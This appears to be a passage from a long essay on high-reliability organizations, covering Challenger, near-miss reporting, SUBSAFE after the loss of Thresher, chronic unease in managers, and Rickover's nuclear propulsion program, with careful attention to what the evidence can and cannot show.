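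The record also has to come from the system as it runs now, in the conditions it is about to face. No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, so the earlier flights were poor evidence about a launch near freezing, however many there had been. Fine-tuning causes the same problem more slowly. If a plant ran safely for 20 years with four inspectors on each shift and now has two, those 20 years are weak evidence that it is safe with two.

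Justified confidence and complacency may feel the same, but people who are justifiably confident can usually say in advance what would change their minds. The O-ring engineers came close to this in 1984, when they set a limit on how much erosion they would accept. The nozzle joint exceeded it the following year. The engineers attributed this to an O-ring that had never seated properly, and flights continued. They may well have been right. But if an organization can always find a reason to continue after exceeding a limit, the limit does not constrain it, and the organization's confidence no longer depends on what happens.

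A critic could fairly object that NASA would never have flown if it had stopped for every anomaly. The formula for the best criterion shows when stopping is justified. If only one warning in a thousand is real, but missing a real one does ten thousand times as much harm as a needless delay, it is right to stop even when the evidence leans somewhat against the warning. But if a missed warning does only ten times as much harm as a delay, the same warnings deserve much less attention, and people who stop for all of them waste money and probably teach their colleagues to ignore them.

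## How high-reliability organizations keep people wary, and what it costs

High-reliability organizations keep people wary through routines that give them something to worry about, such as near-miss reports, drills, inspections, duplicate checks and retraining. They depend less on telling people to stay alert, which does little good in a plant where nothing has gone wrong for ten years. Each routine takes time and money, and each can stop working without anyone noticing.

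Reason (1997) defends this practical approach in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. He argues that adults' values are very hard to change, but managers can change what people do at work, and shared practices largely shape an organization's culture. He thinks the best, and perhaps only, way to keep people wary when there are no accidents to learn from is to collect the right information about errors, near misses and the condition of the system. He calls it an informed culture when the people who run the system have this information and keep it current.

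An informed culture needs people to report their own errors, which they will do only if they expect fair treatment. It also needs authority to pass in a crisis to whoever has the right skills, as it does on a carrier's flight deck. Finally, it needs managers who draw the right conclusions from the reports and act on them. Reason calls these the reporting, just, flexible and learning cultures. He thinks the learning culture is probably the easiest to set up and the hardest to make work.

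Reason is more confident that such a culture prevents accidents than his evidence justifies. In 1995, a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied 42-fold among the world's airlines, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributes most of the difference to safety culture. But he does not measure the airlines' cultures, and the airlines also differed in money, airports and national regulators.

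### Reporting near misses

A near-miss reporting system depends on accounts that often only the people involved can give, and they may have good reasons to keep quiet. American pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power over them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licenses. The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation that involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, provided the pilot sent the report within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. NASA staff remove anything that could identify the pilot, phone the pilot to confirm this, and later destroy the original report.

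NASA's reporting system received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, the staff alert whoever can fix it. The system meets all five conditions that Reason lists for getting good reports: protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, separation between those who collect reports and those who punish, quick and useful feedback, and a form that is easy to fill in.

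Reason wants to keep some blame, because colleagues usually know who the reckless people are and lose respect for a system that lets them carry on. He recommends asking whether someone else with similar training would probably have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, there is little point in punishing the individual. He guesses that 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

Reporting can break down if a manager disciplines even one person for what they reported, or if people hear nothing back about their reports. The number of reports is also hard to interpret. At British Airways, pilots' safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while those the airline put in its two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reason takes this as a sign of success, and he may be right. But reports can increase because pilots are more honest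 or because more is going wrong, and the airline assigned the risk categories itself. It also scanned flight recorders for events outside safe limits, a partial check that would reveal some of what pilots had left out.

The direct evidence on accidents is disappointing. Reason describes a Swedish study, mostly of individual injuries, in which a reporting scheme drew more suggestions from workers but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. In a follow-up, workers learned to recognize and interpret critical incidents, and injuries became 56 percent less severe, but accidents were just as frequent. Reason concludes that people need to know clearly what counts as an incident. The results also suggest that reports alone prevent few accidents, which matters for the hospitals that later modeled their systems partly on aviation's.

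### Drills, duplicate checks and retraining

US Navy crews drill on simulated floods, fires and serious equipment failures, which the Navy calls "casualties". The crews get experience that would be too dangerous to acquire by trial and error, and their instructors find out what they cannot yet do. Air traffic controllers also train with simulations. When the wind shifts and they have to reroute dozens of aircraft, they gather around the screens and compare the traffic with the patterns they practiced in training.

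Drills are easy to weaken under pressure. Rochlin and colleagues report that when the Navy cut two weeks from a carrier's workup, the referees of the crew's final training exercise adjusted their evaluation procedures to compensate. The crew passed, but officers and sailors were openly unhappy with their performance. Their dissatisfaction was probably a better indication of their readiness than the passing result. Drills also carry risks. Rochlin and colleagues suspected that the carrier Enterprise ran aground off San Diego partly because it was taking part in a difficult exercise that combined two usually held separately.

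Duplicate checking works when the people checking are unlikely to make the same mistake. If two people each miss one fault in 100, and their misses are independent, they will both miss only one in 10,000. If they share a misunderstanding, the second check may add nothing. Checks on the carriers' arresting gear are nearly independent. The teams that set its engines work in separate compartments, so they can all be wrong together only if the error comes from the tower, where there are further checks. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences.

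Schaffer (2015) describes an example of the second case in *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards*. A military specification for pipe drew on a commercial standard. Over the years, the body responsible for the commercial standard dropped some of the tests or made them optional. The military specification still required them, but distributors misunderstood the change and stopped doing some of them. The Navy's inspectors made the same mistake and accepted the pipe, and shipyards installed it in critical parts of submarines.

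Aircraft carriers have to retrain people constantly, whether or not anyone feels complacent, because experienced people keep leaving. A newly arrived lieutenant commander has a few weeks to absorb what their predecessor knew, and must also train juniors and learn about the next job. Turnover keeps the crew questioning what it does, but the ship also loses knowledge. An officer who turns out to be good at a task may never do it at sea again, and improvements often disappear before they become routine.

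Turnover is tolerable on a carrier because chief petty officers spend long careers in one specialty and move between similar ships. A company that loses half its managers every year and has no such group of veterans would probably get the confusion without the benefit. High turnover is also not necessary for reliability. The air traffic controllers and utility workers in the Berkeley project had very good records while relying on stable teams and long experience.

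### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, combines several of these routines. It began after USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive off New England on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's account in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A brazed pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment to stop the flooding, salt spray caused short circuits, and the reactor shut down. Ice then probably blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks to bring the submarine up.

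During Thresher's last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints on board. However, the cause of the sinking remains in dispute. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, notes that a leak at such depth should have been very loud, and acoustic experts say that recordings of the sinking contain no such sound. The Navy's case for reform also rested on investigators' findings of deficient specifications, construction, maintenance and operating procedures.

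SUBSAFE is deliberately narrow. It is meant to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Mission success is outside its scope, and separate programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor. For each submarine, a set of books lists the structures and systems that SUBSAFE covers. The narrow scope probably makes strictness easier to sustain, since an organization that declares everything critical will soon have to make exceptions.

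For each part within the boundary, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records such as weld forms and test results, signed by the people who did the work. Sullivan says that without this evidence the Navy has no basis for certification, however good the work was. Anyone who later opens up a certified system has to document the work and restore the system to its certified condition. Before sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a certifying official with two others present, one responsible for technical requirements and one for safety and quality. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

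Auditors examine both ships and organizations. In a certification audit, they check a planned sample of one submarine's records and installed equipment. In a functional audit, they check whether a shipyard, contractor or office, including the Navy's own headquarters, has procedures that can produce acceptable work and follows them. Schaffer, then deputy director of the office that runs the program, says private firms authorized to work aboard submarines have a functional audit every two years. Every organization must also audit itself before the headquarters team arrives, so the Navy can compare the organization's findings with the team's.

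All staff, from entry-level workers to three-star admirals, must attend training on the loss of Thresher every year and pass an exam. They watch a video and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while an instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. Speakers on the anniversary have included the daughter of one of Thresher's crew, in 2011, and a retired captain who had been on watch at a shipyard when the message came that Thresher was lost, in 2012.

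Even with all this, wariness faded over two decades. In 1984, the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole program, and audits and a series of SUBSAFE component failures then led to a deeper review. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", a lax attitude to some aspects of submarine configuration, and people who had begun to treat standards as goals instead of hard requirements. The program's routines still helped the Navy discover the problem before it lost a certified submarine, whereas NASA lost a shuttle in the same period.

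The later failures that Schaffer describes have less to do with attitude. One supplier of a nickel-copper alloy stopped adding extra aluminum at the start of melting because the aluminum ended up in the end of the ingot, which workers later cut off. Without the extra aluminum, they needed to cut off more, but nobody retrained the operator. The supplier took its test samples too far from the end to show the weakness. In another case, the Navy asked both a distributor and the original mill for the same record and found that the copies differed. The distributor had been altering genuine records to cover other orders, and its owner went to jail. The Navy would probably not have discovered the fraud without the mill's copy, however carefully it read the distributor's paperwork.

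### What the submarine record can prove

Sullivan reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. From the start of SUBSAFE to his testimony in 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Cox reported in 2018 that the Navy had still not lost a fully certified submarine. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in the 40 years to 2003. The chance of one or none would have been less than 1 in 30,000, so luck is a very poor explanation for the drop.

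It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. Cox's list includes 12 commissioned submarines that sank in accidents between 1915 and 1963, excluding the Second World War. Five had been in collisions, and one had run aground. SUBSAFE does not prevent collisions, though it may help a damaged submarine get back to the surface. Only four or five of the 12 sank in the way the program aims to prevent. At that rate, the Navy would have expected three or four such losses from 1963 to 2003, and the chance of having none would have been about 2 to 4 percent. This is still encouraging but much weaker evidence, and the calculation doesn't account for changes in the number of submarines and how they operated.

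How Scorpion is classified also matters. The submarine sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan told Congress the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated. But the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the court of inquiry could not determine the cause, and Cox says a later technical group could not reach a definitive judgment either. An account printed in the Congressional Record (1999) describes a reduced overhaul and leaking valves that limited Scorpion to a depth of 300 feet. If water came in through a defective part, the chance of seeing no more than one such loss rises to between 8 and 15 percent.

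A comparison with the Soviet Union helps a little in judging SUBSAFE's effect. Cox lists five Soviet or Russian nuclear submarines that sank at sea between 1970 and 2000, so modern technology alone did not end such losses. But four of the five sank after fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE does not cover, so the US Navy must have avoided similar losses through its other programs, its crews or good luck.

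Counting only lost submarines can also make the record look better than it is. The count leaves out USS Guitarro, which sank at a shipyard pier in 1969, before she was finished, because the Navy raised and completed her. It also leaves out USS Miami, which the Navy retired after a shipyard worker set a fire that badly damaged her in 2012. USS San Francisco may be the clearest case in SUBSAFE's favor. She hit an underwater mountain at high speed in 2005, and one man died and the bow was badly damaged, but she reached the surface. Even if SUBSAFE deserves most of the credit for the record, nobody can tell whether the audits, the signed evidence or the recording of the collapsing hull mattered most, because the Navy has used them together.

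### Chronic unease in managers

Psychologists have tried to study wariness itself rather than the routines that produce it. Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, found that writers often used the term "chronic unease" but seldom defined it. They coded the descriptions in nine articles and identified five components of chronic unease. Two are personality traits, pessimism and a propensity to worry. The other three are abilities: vigilance, flexible thinking, and "requisite imagination", roughly the ability to picture how things might go wrong.

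For *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, Fruhen and Flin (2016) interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy sector and coded what they said. Flexible thinking came up most often and requisite imagination least. Experience also emerged as a theme. The managers associated their unease with seeking information and showing commitment to safety. They thought it was good for safety, had mixed effects on their teams, and was bad for the business and for themselves.

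Fruhen and Flin suggest that the five components could be the basis for a measure, but interviews with 27 people do not yet provide one, and neither study tested whether uneasy managers have fewer accidents. The managers' belief that unease improves safety is weak evidence, since people in hazardous industries have probably heard for years that it does. An uneasy manager also does not necessarily make an organization wary. A manager who worries alone may become exhausted or frighten people into hiding bad news.

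A direct test of whether chronic unease prevents serious accidents would need a very large sample. Suppose a typical site has one serious accident in 100 years, and chronic unease halves that risk. Researchers would need about 4,700 site-years in each group, or 470 sites per group for ten years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Understandably, they use interviews, surveys and minor injuries instead. But minor injuries may have different causes from disasters, so reducing them may do little to prevent disasters.

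### One real alarm in 102

A hypothetical plant shows why checks are hard to defend even when they work well. Suppose a serious fault occurs in one of every 10,000 shifts. The checks catch 99 percent of faults and raise a false alarm in 1 percent of sound shifts. In a million shifts, the plant can expect these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 99 | 1 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 |

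Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or one in 102. The checks are very accurate, but almost every alarm is false because faults are so rare.

Suppose the plant runs three shifts a day and a manager stays for three years. The manager will see about 33 alarms, and there is a 72 percent chance that none of them will be real. In that case, if each false alarm costs $10,000 in lost work, the manager will have spent about $330,000 without catching a fault, and cutting the checks will look like good management. There is also a 72 percent chance that no serious fault will occur in the three years after the cut, so the decision will probably still look right afterward.

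The calculation changes when it includes the accidents that the checks prevent. If a missed fault costs $50 million, the expected loss from three years without checks is about $16 million, while the false alarms from three years with them cost $330,000. Leaving aside the cost of doing the checks, they are worth keeping as long as a missed fault costs more than about 101 times as much as a false alarm. But the savings never appear in the alarm log, and if the manager drops the checks, the resulting accident may not happen until a successor is in charge.

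A better way to cut false alarms than abandoning the checks is to follow each alarm with a second, independent check of the same accuracy before stopping work. About half of the alarms that passed both checks would be real, and the plant would still catch 98 percent of faults. The benefit depends on the second check being independent, which is hard to guarantee, as the Navy's misread pipe specification shows. It also depends on having time to confirm an alarm, which a sailor who sees a danger on a flight deck usually does not have.

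### The strain on people

Wariness costs money in false alarms and extra checks, and it also strains the people who have to maintain it. One source of strain is role conflict, in which people face demands they cannot fully meet at the same time. Carrier officers negotiating the next day's flights, for example, have to protect their own units from excessive demands while asking as much as they can of other units. Colleagues whose job is to notice their mistakes also watch them work.

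Constant wariness does not make everyone miserable. One carrier captain told Rochlin and colleagues that a hundred things outside his control could wreck his career, but that he would never have a better job. People who enjoy such responsibility may be more likely to join and stay, so a study of current crew could easily underestimate the strain. An employer that imposes the same demands on people who never chose them is likely to cause more resentment.

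Wariness also takes many skilled people, and an organization can run short of them. Sullivan told Congress that his command, faced with downsizing and an aging workforce in 1998, had hired more than 1,000 engineers for a net gain of only 300. Because of further mandated cuts, he worried about its ability to oversee submarine construction and maintenance. Downsizing and retirement, rather than strain, may explain most of the departures. But the experienced engineers who stayed had to train the new ones as well as do their own work, so adding checks without adding people could easily leave too little time for both.

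### When wariness becomes ritual

A routine can outlive the worry that led to it. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about an inspecting officer who asks what one step in a gun drill is for. Nobody knows until a veteran of the First World War recognizes that it was for holding the horses. The story comes from Jan Brunvand, a folklorist known for collecting urban legends, so it may never have happened. But according to the book, high-reliability organizations probably have obsolete steps too.

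Reason gives a more worrying explanation of how rituals survive. People in an organization tend to repeat whatever makes them less anxious, whether or not it makes them safer. They don't want to stop and see if the danger is still there, because stopping would bring the anxiety back. Writing another procedure after every incident can work this way. So can annual training, if people leave it less wary because they feel they have dealt with the problem for another year.

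A repetitive routine can still find problems. SUBSAFE's audits rely on fixed checklists and formal presentations, but in the 1980s they turned up discrepancies that helped prompt a major review. A routine also doesn't depend on anyone's mood. An inspector who no longer expects to find a bad weld may still find one if the procedure requires them to examine the weld properly and sign for it.

This reply works only if somebody checks that the routine still catches faults. A long run of clean inspections could mean that the organization has few faults or that the inspectors have stopped looking. One way to tell is to plant faults and count how many the inspectors catch, as security agencies do when they project images of fake weapons onto airport X-ray screens. The test needs many planted faults, for the same reason that 24 safe shuttle flights proved so little. Inspectors would have to catch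 299 in a row to support the 99 percent figure in the hypothetical plant. The planted faults also have to resemble the ones that could cause a disaster, which is difficult when the organization has not yet thought of them.

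## How the nuclear navy built a subculture inside the US Navy

The group that designed and ran the US Navy's nuclear reactors is one of the best-documented reliability subcultures. In 1946, the Navy sent Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn from people who had worked on the atomic bomb. He ran the resulting program until 1982. His office, Naval Reactors, belonged partly to the Navy and partly to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology. It developed the reactors and selected and trained their operators. The Navy commanded the ships, and many of its senior officers wanted Rickover removed.

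Rickover urged the AEC's historians to write about his program. In *Nuclear Navy*, Hewlett and Duncan (1974) explain that they hoped to find a "magic formula" that others could use. They had unrestricted access to his files and staff, and his office could challenge their draft only on facts and secrecy. But they foresaw difficulty because neither Rickover nor his staff could define the formula. Anyone copying the program would face the same problem.

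### Choosing the people

Rickover insisted on interviewing everyone who entered the program. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, by a former deputy manager of his office, traces this practice to his time on a battleship. When a large group of new seamen came aboard one Sunday, Rickover read their files and listed the most promising. The next day he got everyone on his list for the engineering department, because nobody else had asked for them.

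The Navy narrowed the field before candidates reached Rickover. Future commanders of nuclear ships generally needed to have finished in the top half of their Naval Academy class or done equally well elsewhere. Three members of his staff interviewed each candidate, looking for hard workers who could reason through an unusual emergency. Each interviewer had to write an assessment before comparing notes with the others, so that one person's mistake would not influence the rest.

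The interviews sometimes revealed weaknesses that the Navy's own performance reports did not show. The Navy once proposed an officer with uniformly outstanding reports as second in command of the carrier Enterprise. All three interviewers thought him unsuitable, and he had never qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. The deputy manager called the captain who had rated him outstanding. The captain admitted he had seen little of the officer and had not thought much of what he saw. But he had assumed that anyone with such a senior job must be good, and he did not want to spoil the officer's record.

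A submarine officer who had made twelve wartime patrols gives a much harsher account in the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990). He describes Rickover's own interviews as abusive and capricious, a way to dominate frightened people up to sixty years younger. Rickover seldom brought up nuclear engineering, he says, and the candidates he rejected were as able as those he accepted. If he is right, the earlier screening probably did most of the useful selection. Nobody can check this by comparing how the two groups performed, because the candidates Rickover rejected never ran a reactor. The deputy manager thinks the interviews were also useful because they let Rickover set the standard in person and his staff knew that he was judging them too.

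### Training, reports and responsibility

New officers went to a nuclear power school and then trained on a prototype, a working reactor plant on land. They had to qualify again aboard ship and later pass a difficult engineer's examination at Naval Reactors. Outside examiners also tested each ship's crew at regular intervals, so even captains with long records still faced examinations.

Rickover went outside the chain of command to learn about problems. His representatives in shipyards and factories sent him weekly reports that only he read, which earned them the name "Rickover's spies". Captains of nuclear ships also wrote to him about their reactors. At the first prototype, Mark I in Idaho, he wanted his representative and the contractor's senior engineer to speak to him on the same telephone call, so each could hear what the other said.

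This system broke most of Reason's rules for getting honest reports, because the man who received the reports could also ruin the careers of the people they named. It may have worked because his representatives mostly reported other people's faults, whereas near-miss schemes rely on people reporting their own. Hiding a defect was also risky because several people were watching the same work. A company that made people fear for their careers but had no independent observers would probably just hear less bad news.

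Rickover also insisted that a named person be responsible for every task. He argued that if nobody could point to that person when something went wrong, nobody had ever really been responsible. He took responsibility himself in June 1953, during Mark I's first long run. The physicists needed 24 hours of data, but he ordered a 100-hour run. The crew marked their imaginary progress across the Atlantic on a chart. At about the sixtieth hour, a coolant pump began to make strange noises and some of the nuclear instruments became erratic. People at the site asked to stop. Rickover, by then back in Washington, refused, and they kept going until the chart showed they had reached Ireland.

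A distant manager had overruled the people next to the equipment, as would happen before the Challenger launch. Hewlett and Duncan defend the decision by saying that the people who wanted to stop were worried about damage to the steam machinery, not about safety, and that the reactor was running well. Their defense is reasonable, although they wrote it knowing that the run had succeeded, and a cautious engineer might have worried more about the pump. The decision shows that Rickover's wariness was selective. He would risk expensive machinery to learn its limits, as long as he believed the reactor was safe.

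### How procedure and culture worked together

Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender drew on their naval service for a 1995 article about nuclear submarines. As Talking About Organizations' *Culture and High Reliability* summarizes it, they argued that a submarine's culture and formal structure reinforce each other and together produce high reliability. Their argument is close to Weick's answer to Perrow but adds written procedures. Headquarters controls routine work through these procedures, and the habits Rickover instilled lead people to follow them when nobody is watching and to speak up when a procedure does not fit the situation.

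Their experience was a good source for this argument because manuals rarely record habits of this kind. It is weaker evidence about causes, because people who did well in a demanding service may credit its culture, and a study of one kind of ship cannot show what happens when the procedures stay the same but the culture is weaker.

Oliver, a retired submarine admiral, describes a near miss that fits their argument but also complicates it. In about 1966, he was on watch in the engineering spaces of USS George Washington Carver while the crew charged the battery. Charging gives off hydrogen, which fans had to carry away. The officer directing the submarine ordered the crew to shut all watertight doors, a standard precaution before coming to periscope depth, and this cut off the airflow. Oliver stopped the charge at once, but the hydrogen rose from about 1.5 percent to around 7.5 percent, close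 to the roughly 8 percent at which it would have become explosive.

Oliver had the formal authority to stop the charge, and he knew enough to use it without waiting for permission. But the officer who gave the order was also following procedure. The precaution came from diesel submarines, where it had been safe because the engines drew plenty of air past the battery during a charge. The Carver's crew stopped using it that night, and Oliver sent a letter up the chain of command. Three years later, he joined Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, and found its crew still using it. The rest of the fleet had not learned from the Carver's well-trained crew.

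### Technical knowledge against rank

The Navy moved its officers to new jobs every few years. This gave them broad experience and meant the Navy never had to depend on one specialist. Authority therefore had to belong to the job, so that people would obey whoever held it. In March 1953, Rear Admiral Homer Wallin, who headed the Bureau of Ships, told a congressional committee that several other captains were well qualified to do Rickover's job. Rickover and his staff thought this was senseless. They believed that authority should go to people who had proved they could do the particular job, and that military rank had no place in the office.

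Rotating officers between jobs protects a navy from losing its only expert and stops officers from treating their jobs as personal property. Rickover's approach keeps a reactor out of the hands of someone who has the right rank but does not understand the machine. On aircraft carriers, skill also overrides rank, but only while the tempo is high. Rickover wanted technical competence to come first permanently in his part of the Navy, which was much harder for other officers to accept.

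Older submariners also resented the loss of independence. Diesel submarine captains had made their names in the Second World War through initiative, often far from any superior, while Rickover's operators worked from written procedures and had to justify departing from them. A Naval Submarine League introduction to Oliver's book describes how Rickover had to replace these war heroes with "young whippersnappers armed with slide rules". He allowed operators little freedom partly because he thought even a small reactor accident would get him removed from his job and set back the whole program. An operator who improvised could put the future of every other nuclear ship at risk, a much wider danger than that of a wartime captain's gamble, which mostly threatened his own ship.

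Rickover also wanted people in the program to argue. Oliver quotes his view that free discussion requires "an atmosphere unembarrassed by any suggestion of authority". But according to the foreword to Duncan's book, the program had only one ultimate authority, and anyone slow to discover this was likely to lose their job. Perhaps Rickover tolerated disagreement about engineering much better than challenges to his authority.

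### The 1953 promotion dispute

The Navy nearly got rid of Rickover through its ordinary promotion system. Captains whom a selection board passed over twice generally had to retire. Time's *The Man in Tempo 3* reports that a board of nine admirals passed him over in July 1951, and that such boards kept no records and gave no reasons. Another board passed him over again a year later, so he faced retirement on June 30, 1953, at age 53.

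Only about one captain in twenty could become an admiral, so it was not unusual that Rickover was passed over. Hewlett and Duncan think personal dislike and religious prejudice contributed to the opposition to Rickover, who came from a Jewish family, but that the disagreement over what kind of officer a modern navy needed was more fundamental. Many of his superiors thought his single-minded pursuit of his own project made him unfit for broader responsibilities, though it also made him an excellent project manager.

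Wallin suggested that Rickover retire as a captain and return to the same job. Rickover feared that this would weaken his authority over the rest of the Navy. He disregarded rank inside his office but needed it to deal with everyone outside.

Rickover's staff turned to Congress and the press. They helped prepare material for Congressman Sidney Yates, who argued in February 1953 that the Navy was throwing away its best nuclear expert because the admirals disliked him. Yates also introduced a bill to put civilians on selection boards. Senator Henry Jackson, who had got to know Rickover while they waited for a nuclear test in the Pacific, took up the case in the Senate. On February 26, the Senate Armed Services Committee announced that it was holding up the promotions of 39 other captains while it investigated the selection system.

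The Navy gave way, and Secretary Robert Anderson announced a specially instructed board, which Time reported would choose a new rear admiral qualified in nuclear propulsion. Hewlett and Duncan describe two boards. One in March kept several engineering captains on for another year, including one with nuclear experience. The regular July board then had to choose an admiral with the same experience. The engineers on the July board refused to vote for Rickover. The line officers, who command ships and fleets, cast the deciding votes for him to avoid a fight with Congress that might have damaged the selection system.

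Rickover's supporters in Congress backed him on his promise and reputation, before the program had a safety record. Mark I did not start up until March 30, more than a month after the committee intervened. Rickover's victory gave him more independence but also left him more isolated, because he had threatened a system that other officers thought was fair.

### A small part of each submarine

Rickover never controlled a whole submarine. Oliver says the traditional Navy was responsible for about 90 percent of each one. As with SUBSAFE, the narrow scope probably helped keep standards strict, but it also meant that a captain could have an excellent reactor and poor support for the rest of the ship.

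Before Thresher sank in 1963, the Bureau of Ships ordered the shipyard to test her pipe joints throughout her maintenance period. The yard stopped partway through because the work had become difficult. According to Oliver, Thresher's captain received a copy of the decision to stop. Captains who rejected such decisions had to stand up to more senior officers with more technical training, who could point to the cost of each day's delay.

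Nearly twenty years later, the captain of USS Plunger did refuse an order to sail. The Navy urgently needed a submarine to follow a Soviet missile submarine across the Pacific, and the White House was applying pressure. Plunger had a fault that would take about forty hours to repair. When the squadron commander ordered the ship to sea at once, the captain told him to find a different captain. Plunger left two days later with the fault repaired, and both men later became admirals. The story is encouraging, but it may not be typical, because people whose careers ended after a refusal are less likely to be invited to tell their stories.

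The split in responsibility could also matter during an accident, when somebody had to consider the reactor and the ship together. The pipe joint that probably failed on Thresher was in the ordinary Navy's area of responsibility, but the reactor shutdown that left her without propulsion was in Rickover's. Shutting down a reactor usually makes it safer, but a submarine taking on water at great depth needs power to reach the surface.

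### Two posts, then a law

Rickover's two posts gave him more power than their rank suggested. He was a branch chief at the AEC and ran a division several levels down in the Navy's Bureau of Ships, but as an AEC official he could make demands on the bureau from outside. He could also put pressure on it through contractors. When the shipbuilder Electric Boat offered to finish Nautilus four months early, the naval officer in charge of construction must have known that Rickover was behind the offer. The bureau was already likely to miss the original date, but it authorized overtime and moved other work to different yards. Rickover accepted tight schedules as long as he decided what would be sacrificed to meet them.

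Rickover controlled who could serve on a nuclear submarine because he decided who could operate the prototype reactors. The AEC owned the prototypes and held him responsible for their safety, and nobody could get a reactor job aboard ship without training on one. Line officers objected strongly, because a submariner he rejected could never expect to command a nuclear submarine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, whenever anything threatened the interviews, Rickover called on the AEC's commissioners and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The foreword to Duncan's book describes him as treating members of Congress with a deference he never showed the Navy.

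These allies could not get him everything he wanted. In April 1953, the Eisenhower administration halted his aircraft-carrier reactor project to save money, and his efforts to rescue it had little effect.

An arrangement like this can disappear when its founder leaves. Rickover made this more likely because, according to the same foreword, he removed each potential successor as soon as he identified one. He told a congressional committee on January 28, 1982, that the Navy Secretary wanted him out within three to six months. Defense News' *It's Rickover Time* (2020) says the secretary, John Lehman, forced him out because he controlled too much of the Navy. Schratz (1983), in *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*, dates his departure to January 31, after 63 years of continuous active service.

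The next day, President Reagan's Executive Order 12344 took effect. Its text, at the Reagan Library (1982), gives preserving the program's structure and practices as one of its aims. It gave the holder of the office much of what Rickover had obtained for himself:

| | Rickover | Directors under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Two posts | Held one in the Navy and one in the AEC | The same person heads both units, in the Navy and the Department of Energy |
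| Tenure | Depended on support from Congress | Eight years, unless both secretaries agree to shorten or extend it |
| Access | Often went over his superiors' heads | Reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, with direct access to both secretaries |
| Personnel | Interviewed candidates and controlled the prototypes | Has a formal say in selecting, training and assigning people |

The director of the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program must have technical experience in the field but may be a civilian. A naval officer in the job is nominated for full admiral, so promotion boards cannot force out a director the way they nearly forced out Rickover.

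A president can normally cancel an earlier president's order, but Congress prevented that here with a 1984 defense law, so anyone who wants to abolish the arrangement has to persuade Congress. OpenJurist's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* cites the 1984 law as keeping the order in force. The present statute dates from December 2025. According to Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, it replaces an earlier section with similar provisions and keeps the order in force "until changed by law."

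The Navy Secretary alone can no longer remove the director early. But few other safety groups have a second parent institution that could refuse to agree to a removal, and a company's board could vote at its next meeting to repeal any internal rule that offered similar protection.

### The case against Rickover

Rickover used his power in ways that had little to do with safety. The officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan admires what he achieved but compares him to a tyrant who took no account of his own failing abilities. The officer also says that Rickover allowed himself no financial excess, which is hard to reconcile with the gifts he accepted over many years from General Dynamics, the owner of Electric Boat. Lehman formally censured him in 1985 for accepting them. Rickover said that the gifts had never influenced his decisions. Even if that is true, they came from a company whose work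 he supervised, and his independence from the Navy had left few people able to oversee him.

Critics also say that Rickover slowed innovation, and Hewlett and Duncan provide some support for this. Rickover pressed General Electric to withdraw a proposal for another type of reactor so that its laboratory would concentrate on naval work. The AEC's head of reactor development, Lawrence Hafstad, feared that Rickover would simply enlarge the submarine reactor for use in an aircraft carrier, so he gave the first study to another group. Westinghouse examined six designs and found five feasible. Rickover's office then chose one that used ordinary water, as the Nautilus reactor did.

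But Rickover also pursued new technology. In 1951, before Nautilus was finished, his group drafted the Navy's request for a much faster submarine. Keeping to a few types of reactor was also good for safety, because crews and engineers gained more experience with each one. Rickover helped create the slowly changing technology that Leveson and colleagues saw as an advantage of the original HROs, and the Navy gave up some alternatives to get it.

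The complaint that engineering crowded out tactics is harder to judge. One letter in the *Comment and Discussion* section of *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, ran under the heading "We Need Leaders, Not Technocrats". Officers who spend years studying reactors may well have less time to learn how to fight, but American submarines have not fought an enemy fleet since 1945, so neither side can point to results in battle. By the early 1990s, four recent heads of the Navy had served in the nuclear program, but that shows only that the training did not hold back their careers.

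### Culture, design, money and people who could not easily leave

By the Navy's own account, its reactors have run for several thousand reactor-years without a reactor accident. This is an excellent record, but it does not show how much safer they are than other reactors. American commercial plants have also run for several thousand reactor-years, with one major core meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If the two groups had run for equally long and were equally risky, a single meltdown would be as likely to happen at a commercial plant as at a naval reactor. So this difference is weak evidence that the Navy's reactors are safer, and even weaker evidence that its culture is the reason.

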